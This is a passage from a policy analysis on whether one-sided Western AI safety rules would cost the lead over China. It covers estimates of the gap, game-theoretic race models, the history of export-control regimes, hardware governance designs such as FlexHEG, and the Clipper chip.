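| Training steps 19% longer | 92 days | 58 days | 44 days |

A developer that loses 10% of its speed stays four weeks behind where it would have been, both this year and next. But the same feature causes a longer delay if growth slows, for example because data centres cannot get enough electricity.

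These figures probably overstate the loss because they leave out better algorithms. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates from early 2025 that computing power grew 4.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Multiplying the two gives 13.8-fold progress a year, and at that rate a 10% loss of speed causes a delay of only about 15 days.

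A developer could also make up the loss by buying more chips. Making up a 10% loss takes about 11% more chips. On OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026, that would cost about $5.6 billion, if the company could get the chips and the power. Making up a 1% loss would cost about $500 million. A company might reasonably object to either cost, but neither is large enough to decide a race between countries.

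### How long the American lead is

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between two countries' models. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A pause by the leader reduces the forward-looking gap, but almost all published estimates are backward-looking because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

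Epoch AI's benchmark index illustrates the backward-looking measure. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the gap was about seven months. Epoch AI reports the same average gap for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Estimates from the first half of 2026 were similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

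Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the best evidence for a much shorter lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader text ranking. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol placed higher in the rankings of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. If Fable 5, released in June, was the first American model to surpass Kimi K3's level, the gap was between two and seven weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

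Harder tests showed a wider gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On a benchmark of 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison includes capabilities their makers normally block.

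A gap in test scores is a poor measure of how many months China is behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at about 3%, the lowest on record, but on a test where all good models score highly, 3% could represent many months of work. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect.

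Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones in general capability, with a likely range of four to nine months. The estimate could be too low, because these comparisons use released models and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. It could be too high for particular skills, such as front-end coding.

### Why a 25-fold hardware advantage buys only months

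Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Capability rises much more slowly than computing power, so developers must keep multiplying their hardware to make steady progress. If both countries used the same algorithms and progress were equivalent to a 13.8-fold increase in computing power each year, a 25-fold advantage would give a lead of ln 25 ÷ ln 13.8 years, or about 15 months.

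The measured lead is about half of that, partly because Chinese developers use older imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity as well as Huawei's chips. In total they have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 6.1 million for the five largest American developers. By the same formula, that ratio of 2.2 would give a lead of less than four months. This comparison understates the American advantage, however, because the Chinese total is spread over many companies, most of which are not training frontier models.

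Chinese developers have also come close to American models with much less computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, used around 120 times as much training computation as the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, and scored only two points higher. Epoch AI calls its Grok estimate speculative, but even if it is three times too high, Grok 4 still used about 40 times as much. CSIS notes that Western researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains within weeks, so such methods spread in both directions. American companies then use these gains to train better models, and Chinese companies use them to follow.

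Hardware may matter more in the next few years than it has so far, because chips made in 2026 will mostly train later models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cited an analysis projecting that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. By the formula above, halving the ratio would add about three months to the lead if Chinese developers could not compensate through smuggling, renting or copying.

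### What a pause or a cap would cost

If a rule stops all Western training while Chinese developers continue at their previous pace, the West's lead shrinks by as many months as the rule lasts. A three-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to four months, and an eight-month pause would leave the West a month behind. The loss is the same whether chips or inspectors enforce the pause.

A cap on the size of training runs slows developers less, because they can keep improving their algorithms. By the estimates CSIS quotes, algorithms account for ln 3 ÷ ln 13.8, or about 42%, of total progress. A capped developer would therefore lose about 0.58 months of progress for every month the cap held it back, and a seven-month lead would last about a year. The lead might end a little sooner, since researchers often need large experiments to find better algorithms.

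Requiring approval before each training run could cause a short delay or a very long one. If a developer had to wait three months each time but could prepare its next model in the meantime, every model would come out three months late. If the waits added up instead, the third would use up the rest of the West's lead. A legislature could avoid most of the delay by having officials check the plans while the developer was still building its cluster.

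The Chip Security Act would impose none of these burdens, so the objection that one-sided rules handicap the West is a weak argument against the Act, though a strong one against a long pause that binds only American companies.

### A race in which the lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

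A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

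*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader therefore chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, or full safety if the lead is large enough. This supports a common reply to the handicap objection, that a lead is useful because a developer can give up some of it for safety. It also supports the objection, since anything that shortens the lead leaves the developer less to give up for safety.

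Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams and when *μ* is higher, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners. Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk too. But the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows either's capability and two thirds if both teams know both, because teams that discover they are close in capability take more risks. This counts against any regime that would report each side's computing power to the other, though the model does not include an agreement that such reports could support.

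The paper does not cover a rule that binds only one team, but its payoffs are enough to work out the effect of one. The table assumes two teams, full enmity and a lead of 0.3.

| Minimum safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 for the leader only | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.2 | 80% |
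| 0.9 for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 for both | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

A light one-sided rule changes nothing, because the leader would have taken the precautions it requires anyway. A moderate one is the worst choice, because it lets the follower win, but only by taking fewer precautions than the leader would have. A strict rule reduces the danger, because it slows the leader so much that the follower can win while taking more care. Few American politicians would accept a Chinese win in exchange for less danger, but someone who fears disaster much more than Chinese success might. The moderate rule works far better when it applies to both teams.

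### What later models change

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster ends the game for everyone, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls on the developer who ignores safety. Safe developers have an extra cost and advance at speed 1, while unsafe ones advance faster. At speed 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes a twelve-round race in eight rounds. A country that bound its own developers to safety rules would fall behind, but it could still win if its rival's carelessness led to a ruinous accident. The assumption about risk is reasonable for leaked models and failed products but poor for a catastrophe that crosses borders.

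A newer model lets developers change speed during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at its own steady rate, *g*. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at rate *β*. What happens depends on how the danger, summarised in one number, compares with two thresholds:

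- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown from a level start at the safety limit
- between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is stable and all-out racing is not

Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, though they think it may also apply to the United States and China. When the danger is in the middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up worse off than if it had raced. In one worked example, a leader with a small initial advantage earns 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start, a difference of 1.5%. When the danger is above the upper threshold, the leader gains from slowing down briefly even if the rival keeps racing, because the period of safety is worth more than the lead it loses. A government that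 believed the danger was that high would have a selfish reason to restrain its own developers.

*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop but not restart. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit. A firm left racing alone at that point also stops, because it does not want to be destroyed either. This is encouraging for one-sided restraint, but it requires Chinese developers to agree about the danger. The model also assumes that the firms start level. Danger in the model depends only on the most advanced technology, so if an American developer stopped, a Chinese one months behind could catch up without adding to the risk, and would have a reason to stop only once it had caught up.

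### Whether restraint would calm the rival

Supporters of restraint argue that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument and adds that the benefits of racing are easy to overestimate. It rejects the view, which it attributes to advocates of a race, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

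Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk only partly explained them.

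A slowdown in America could therefore make Chinese developers less anxious, or it could have the opposite effect by making the lead look attainable for the first time. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger, because its participants bore their own risks and had no government urging them on. The closest real-world evidence is Tang and Tran's finding that permission to sell H200s apparently left China's chip programme unchanged. This suggests that Beijing's plans respond only weakly to what Washington does.

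### Rules that lapse unless China responds

A time limit on one-sided restraint limits how much of its lead the West could lose. If Congress paused the largest training runs for three months, and the pause ended automatically unless China accepted an equivalent pause, the West would risk at most three months of its lead. A cap that lapsed after six months would risk about three and a half months.

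*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models how such a rule can hold two rivals to a safe pace. Each side slows down as long as the other does, and if either breaks the arrangement, both race permanently. Under the model's conditions, the threat of a permanent race works if both sides prefer slowing down together to racing each other. If Beijing would rather race, it can wait for the American rule to expire and keep the months it gained in the meantime.

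The arrangement also depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is in the middle range, restraint holds only if the delay before detection is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead. Governed chips in American data centres could help prove to China that American developers were complying. But Washington could not use them to monitor training on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a lapsing rule would need inspections or probes on the Chinese side from the start.

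Trust matters as well as speed. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. This is much like a negotiation in which each government offers to act only after the other does.

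Many people who want a slowdown now favour a conditional one. A report described by Fudan University concludes that a single laboratory that paused would fall behind without making the world much safer. It proposes a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare the means of verification, work that would not reduce the West's lead.

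### Copying shortens the lead and slows the overtaking

Critics answer that a seven-month lead doesn't really give the West room to slow down, because Chinese developers can close the gap by copying. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the extraction of American models' capabilities as a Chinese campaign to make up for a shortage of computing power. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

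If copying is that important, the forward-looking gap may be shorter than the backward-looking one, and a pause would use up the lead sooner. During an American pause, Chinese companies could quickly approach the level of the best released models. But they would then have no better models to copy and would have to make further progress with their own research and their own scarce chips, which is harder for companies that depend heavily on copying.

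The effect of a rule also depends on what it delays. A rule that held back release for safety testing, but let training continue, would keep the newest models away from anyone who would copy them for longer. American customers would wait and the companies would lose revenue, but the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one might grow. Anthropic wants to protect the lead in other ways, by tightening controls on computing power and disrupting distillation. Any time these measures add to the lead is time that a safety rule could use.

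### Whether the West could regain a lost lead

The objection is most serious if a lost lead can never be regained. Armstrong and colleagues assume this, since in their race the first team to finish wins everything. On that assumption, a government should never let its developers fall behind near the end, and nobody knows in advance when the end will come.

If the race has no decisive endpoint, the side with more hardware can recover from a delay. A pause on training need not stop companies from buying chips and building data centres, so an American developer could resume with nearly as much computing power as it would otherwise have had. It would have missed some experience and experiments, but might be set back by much less than the length of the pause. Huawei would still be short of memory for its chips. A rule that frightened investors and stopped the building of data centres would be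 much harder to recover from.

Automated research is the main reason to doubt that a lead in chips would protect the West under one-sided rules. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, a country that gets the better system first could pull ahead of a rival with more chips. China lacks the large amount of computing power it would still need to run that system and test its ideas. But an American pause that began shortly before Chinese developers built such a system would be far more dangerous than the same pause a year earlier.

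## Whether supplier regimes that start small attract others

One-sided rules would hurt the West less if other countries, and eventually China, adopted them too. Supplier regimes for nuclear equipment, missiles, chemicals and arms began when a few states that made these technologies agreed on conditions for supplying them, and others later joined. Allies have usually joined much sooner than rivals.

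### How four regimes grew

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with the help of a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. In response, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Its guidelines, published in 1978, listed equipment that members would export only under safeguards, meaning inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

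France was the hardest supplier to persuade and the most important. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join the group without France. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus, so the supplier most likely to undercut the others had the most influence over the terms.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987 with the G7 countries. Its members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and promised to consult one another before selling anything on the regime's control list that another member had refused to sell. According to the MTCR, no other country joined until 1990, and the seven that joined that year were all American allies. Another 11 followed by 1993, and Russia joined in 1995. Since 2004, only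 India has joined, in 2016.

The Australia Group grew out of separate national rules. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons, some made from materials it had bought through ordinary trade. Several countries then restricted exports of such materials, but their rules differed and buyers tried to get around them. In June 1985, 15 countries met to make the rules more alike, according to the Australia Group.

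The fourth regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced CoCom, which Western governments set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's 17 members closed it in March 1994. Wassenaar, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, began in 1996 with Russia among its 33 founders. Moscow never joined CoCom, and by the time it joined Wassenaar, the Cold War had ended and the rules no longer targeted it.

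| Regime | Event behind it | First members | Members now | Moscow | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test | 7 (1975) | 48 | Founder | Joined in 2004 |
| MTCR | Spread of nuclear-capable missiles | 7 (1987) | 35 | Joined in 1995 | Applied in 2004, not admitted |
| Australia Group | Iraq's chemical weapons | 15 (1985) | 42 and the EU | Outside | Outside |
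| Wassenaar Arrangement | End of the Cold War | 33 (1996) | 42 | Founder | Never applied |

The regimes are less successful than these numbers suggest. Iceland and Luxembourg belong to the MTCR, but neither was ever a likely source of missiles. Wider membership also makes rules harder to tighten. Russia has vetoed several additions to Wassenaar's control lists, so a growing number of states and the European Union have adopted those controls outside the arrangement, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*.

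Suppliers outside a regime can also tempt its founders to loosen the rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) says the United States reinterpreted the missile guidelines in July 2020, partly to sell more drones. China, which is not a member, had been selling armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. The waiver in Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department similarly loosen the rules if Chinese AI chips became plentiful.

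### A condition the United States first imposed alone

Nuclear safeguards are the best example of a condition that only some suppliers imposed at first but that later became common. In the 1970s a supplier could require inspection of the reactor it sold, but the buyer could still build a bomb with uninspected equipment. Full-scope safeguards close this gap by requiring the buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

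In September 1975, Britain believed that four of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025). France would not agree. Britain considered a compromise called "contamination", which would have opened any facility that handled inspected material to inspection, but the group did not adopt full-scope safeguards. The group did not meet for more than 13 years after 1977.

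Congress went ahead without the group. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of American supply. Many foreign governments reacted angrily, and the American nuclear industry complained that it would lose business.

American companies' share of reactor exports outside the communist world did fall, from 86% in 1970–73 to less than 50% in 1974–79, according to *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). But a 1977 GAO review had already put the share at 42% for the years after 1972, so most of the fall came before the Act. Foreign companies had learned to build reactors, some of them with technology bought from the United States.

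GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found little evidence that the Act itself had caused American firms to lose sales, although earlier American non-proliferation policies had contributed to lost orders in Brazil and Iran. GAO did judge that American firms were at "some disadvantage" because buyers feared how Washington might apply the law. Most licences for major exports, such as reactors, came late. Uncertainty about American decisions also worried the Gulf states waiting for AI chips in 2025.

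Three years after the Act, no other part of its common export policy had won full acceptance worldwide either. Support for full-scope safeguards came later, country by country. British diplomatic papers summarised in Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023) record that Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland had adopted the condition, and Nonproarchive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023) describes West Germany preparing to do so. In April 1992, 27 countries meeting in Warsaw made full-scope safeguards a common rule for significant new exports, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992). NPT members endorsed the rule in 1995.

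The American law may have helped by giving other governments a standard to copy, but agreement finally came for other reasons. Stewart emphasises the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and France's decision to join the NPT. After both events, the group could agree quickly because most members already had some version of the rule at home.

Supplier controls that took fourteen years to spread came too late to stop Pakistan. By 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices that can run the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Britain restricted its own exports and asked the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland to do the same. Because the suppliers' group was not meeting, other countries adopted controls slowly and unevenly. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. If AI chip rules also took fourteen years to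 spread, they would arrive well after 2030, when Huawei may no longer be short of memory.

### What China joined and what moved it

China joined the Zangger Committee, which interprets the NPT's export rules, in 1997, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It applied to the MTCR that same year, but the members did not admit it. China held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, the last in 2008, but never applied, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

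China has copied some of the rules of supplier regimes it has not joined. PNND, a network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament, lists China among the states that pledged to follow the MTCR's missile guidelines without being members. China's justice ministry has said that some of the items it controls, including drones, come from Wassenaar's list. Members of both regimes welcome this. Wassenaar publishes its lists online, and the MTCR invites every country to follow its guidelines without joining.

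American pressure and rewards helped bring about these changes. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over missile exports to Pakistan, and it lifted them the next year after China promised to observe the missile guidelines. When China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997, it wanted the United States to activate a 1985 agreement that would let American companies sell it nuclear technology. The United States did so the following year.

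Refusing a country entry to one regime can discourage it from applying to another. A 2015 Saferworld report, cited by The Star, found a sense among Chinese policy elites that Beijing was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the MTCR had admitted it. In 2022 China's foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn existing regimes into "a new COCOM". Beijing would view a chip regime that began with a list of forbidden buyers headed by China in the same way.

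Joining does not guarantee compliance either. After entering the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China built more reactors for Pakistan, which lacks full-scope safeguards, and argued that an earlier agreement exempted the reactors. Stewart notes similar doubts about Russia, which agreed in 1994 to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant. If China joined a chip regime, other members would still need a way to check what it did with its Ascend chips.

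### How the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to do the same. This put American machine makers at risk of losing customers to ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July and the first new Dutch ones in September, so two important suppliers had joined within a year of the American restrictions.

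Washington's efforts had begun earlier. After a Chinese chipmaker ordered one of ASML's most advanced machines in 2018, American officials reportedly campaigned to stop the Dutch government from licensing the sale. Washington also had leverage over both governments, because they depend on the United States for their defence and because it could threaten to apply its own export rules to ASML's machines, which contain American technology. It was not asking either government to limit its own country's use of the machines.

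Even so, allied controls did not fully match American ones. Chinese factories can still buy some foreign equipment that American firms may not sell them, which is why Congress is still considering the MATCH Act in December 2026. Allies also have to guess how long an American rule will last. Chatham House points out that President Trump scrapped a broad rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress pushed for tighter ones. A Dutch or Japanese minister who adopts a costly restriction to follow Washington runs the risk that Washington will later drop its own.

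### Which conditions hold for AI chips

The regimes grew most easily when there were few suppliers, when newcomers depended on the founders, when a shock made the danger obvious, and when joining brought a reward.

AI chips have few suppliers. The United States could write the rules for nearly all Western designs by itself, and it has already persuaded two allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. But one country's opposition can weaken a supplier regime. French opposition was enough to keep full-scope safeguards out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's common rules until 1992. Chinese designers now supply only about 4% of new AI computing power, so they are much less able to undercut a regime than they may be in 2030.

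China also depends on the founders for Korean memory, foreign chipmaking machines and about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad. But the United States has already restricted most of these, so it has less left to threaten. Its remaining leverage comes largely from the access it could restore. The Netherlands, by contrast, had a valuable trade with America to protect.

Nearly every period of rapid growth in these regimes followed a shock. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's nuclear test and became active again after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. No AI accident or attack has yet had a similar effect on governments. After such a shock, governments could agree much faster if they already had tested designs and national rules, as the nuclear suppliers did in 1992.

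Rewards have worked when they were concrete. In 1993 Russia agreed to follow the missile guidelines and cut back a sale of rocket technology to India, and in return gained access to American space business. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks India may have joined in 2016 partly because membership gave its own missiles legitimacy. The 1978 Act promised reliable nuclear fuel to countries that accepted its conditions, but GAO found that these assurances either gave little incentive or had not materialised.

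For a country like Malaysia, an obvious reward for joining is more chips on easier terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud computing, which would let auditors see what more users were doing. A reward for Beijing is harder to find, since it has held back imports of H200s that Washington was willing to license. Blackwell chips might tempt it more, if Congress allowed their sale. Allies could therefore join a regime on exported chips within a year or two, but China has little reason to join without a shock or a better offer.

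### Controlling buyers and restraining oneself

The regimes are a poor guide to rules that would bind American developers, because their founders mostly restricted what other countries could get. The nuclear guidelines of the 1970s covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons. One of Britain's stated aims was to keep the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear power. Stewart writes that in the early 1990s some nuclear powers again made sure new controls would not hamper their own weapons programmes.

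A location check on exported chips fits this pattern because the United States would lose some sales at most and wouldn't be restricting its own developers. A limit on training in Texas doesn't fit it, and the history of these regimes gives no reason to expect that China would copy such a limit. Beijing might find it much easier to require location checks on Huawei's Ascend chips sold to Egypt than to limit what DeepSeek trains at home.

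A closer precedent for self-restraint is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. It kept custody of the artillery warheads while allied armies held guns that could fire them, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021). Warsaw Pact members and neutral powers objected that American control was incomplete.

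In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, because locks on American weapons alone would still make it harder for a rogue officer, a thief or an allied government to use one. Later that year a Pentagon official described the locks in public, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own. Soviet engineers developed comparable controls, but it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

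The locks restrained everyone except the president, who could still authorise the release of the codes, so they are a good precedent for features that protect a chip or a model from people its owner has not authorised. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists hardware that protects a model's weights from extraction as one possible safeguard. OpenAI or Google would have reason to want such hardware whatever China did. A cap on training is different because it would restrain the developer, whose role here corresponds to the president's.

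A country's willingness to use locks on its nuclear weapons also depends on who builds them. China asked for American help with these locks in the early 1990s, but the United States refused because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons. After 2001, American officials considered sharing the technology with Pakistan. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected any American device in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". Countries could copy the general idea of a lock without having to trust an American device.

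### Whether acting first gives away leverage

Negotiators might object that the United States should not restrain its own developers before talks begin, because it could offer that restraint in exchange for concessions. If it acts first, China benefits without giving anything in return and has less reason to accept restraints of its own.

The strength of this objection depends on whether China wants the measure. China would gain from a cap on American training runs, so if Washington adopted one without conditions, it would give up something it could have bargained with. A location check on exported Nvidia chips would make smuggling into China harder, and Beijing has denounced the bill that would require it. Adopting the check would give Beijing nothing, and Washington might later offer to relax it in return for Chinese checks on Huawei's Ascend chips.

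The United States can also lose leverage by waiting. In 1976 GAO argued that the country would have the best chance of promoting its non-proliferation policies if it continued to dominate nuclear sales, but expected a growing number of suppliers to share the market. Nvidia's position today is stronger than American reactor makers' was then, but conditions on its chips will matter less to a buyer who can get a good Ascend chip instead.

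The United States agreed to common guidelines with other nuclear suppliers and still set stricter rules of its own. In 1975 it accepted weak guidelines so that France would stay in the group, and in 1978 it imposed a stricter condition on its own exports. But when it tried to extend that condition to existing agreements, many governments were reluctant to renegotiate, and GAO found that the effort strained relations with some of them. GAO also warned that the annual review of American conditions could make partners fear new demands at any time.

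For chips, this is a reason to make the checks stable and predictable for buyers, and to keep limits on American developers as something to offer China. An American limit that lapses unless China responds avoids much of the problem, because China would have to act to keep the benefit.

### Designs that both sides could inspect

Chinese officials have good reasons to distrust a governance feature designed by an American company. Nvidia has to obey American law and signs its own firmware, so Washington could perhaps order it to change what the feature does. Buyers also can't fully inspect a chip as complex as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, and a hidden switch might need very few of them. The United States, in turn, would worry that Huawei or the Chinese government could tamper with a feature on Huawei's Ascend chips to hide a training run. A feature used to support an agreement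 would have to address both concerns.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are one attempt. In Ansari's description, a small processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It monitors all instructions and data passing in and out, so it can count operations and apply agreed rules. FlexHEG's designers recommend building it from open-source security hardware, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Chinese and American engineers could then study the same published design, which would be far simpler than the AI chip.

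They would also have to check that factories had built what the design showed. Each side could pick finished processors at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the published plans. Suppose someone had altered 1% of them. If inspectors could recognise an altered processor, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Destroying 300 small processors would be cheap, but recognising a well-hidden change is difficult. A larger sample does not help if the inspectors don't know what to look for.

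Even with a trustworthy extra processor, the main chip could not be inspected. All outside data would have to pass through the processor, so it could block an obvious shutdown command sent to a hidden switch in the main chip, but it might miss one disguised as ordinary data. Passing everything through one small processor could slow the main chip, and Ansari says nobody has yet published a solution. The processor would also be a single point of failure.

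Control over the processor's updates matters as much as its original design. If the US government alone could sign new rules for the processor, China would have little reason to accept it, even if its circuits were open. The processor could instead require both governments to sign every change. Each would then have a veto, as members of the supplier regimes do, and might block a change the other considered urgent.

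Ansari argues that governments should expect tampering with such hardware to leave evidence an inspector can find, which is more realistic than expecting the hardware to be impossible to break into. IAEA seals similarly show whether someone has opened a container. This standard would still require American inspectors to examine Ascend chips in China and Chinese inspectors to examine Nvidia chips in the United States. Huawei could build the extra processor itself from the published plans, so neither country would have to install the other's hardware.

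## The Clipper chip and the encryption export controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried before to put its own controls inside privately owned hardware. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with a court order decrypt them. American law also limited exports of strong encryption that lacked such access. By 2000 the government had dropped the chip and lifted most of the export limits. In a statement published in English and Chinese, Nvidia has since cited Clipper as a warning against kill switches and backdoors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

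### How Clipper left a key for officials

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. American officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip to replace the device's encryption. Matt Blaze (2011), who was a researcher at AT&T, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government won the company over by agreeing to buy a large number of devices with the new chip. AT&T then recalled the original model.

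In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the White House called the Clipper chip scheme voluntary but left open whether it would later seek legal limits on stronger encryption.

Officials could listen to a Clipper call as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a key for that call, and their chips encrypted it with a secret NSA algorithm.
2. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key. The chip locked the copy with its own permanent key, and then locked the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips.
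3. An officer tapping the line used a special decoder to open the block and read the serial number.
4. The officer showed proof of legal authority to two agencies, each of which held one part of that chip's permanent key.
5. The decoder combined the parts, recovered the call's key and unscrambled the conversation.

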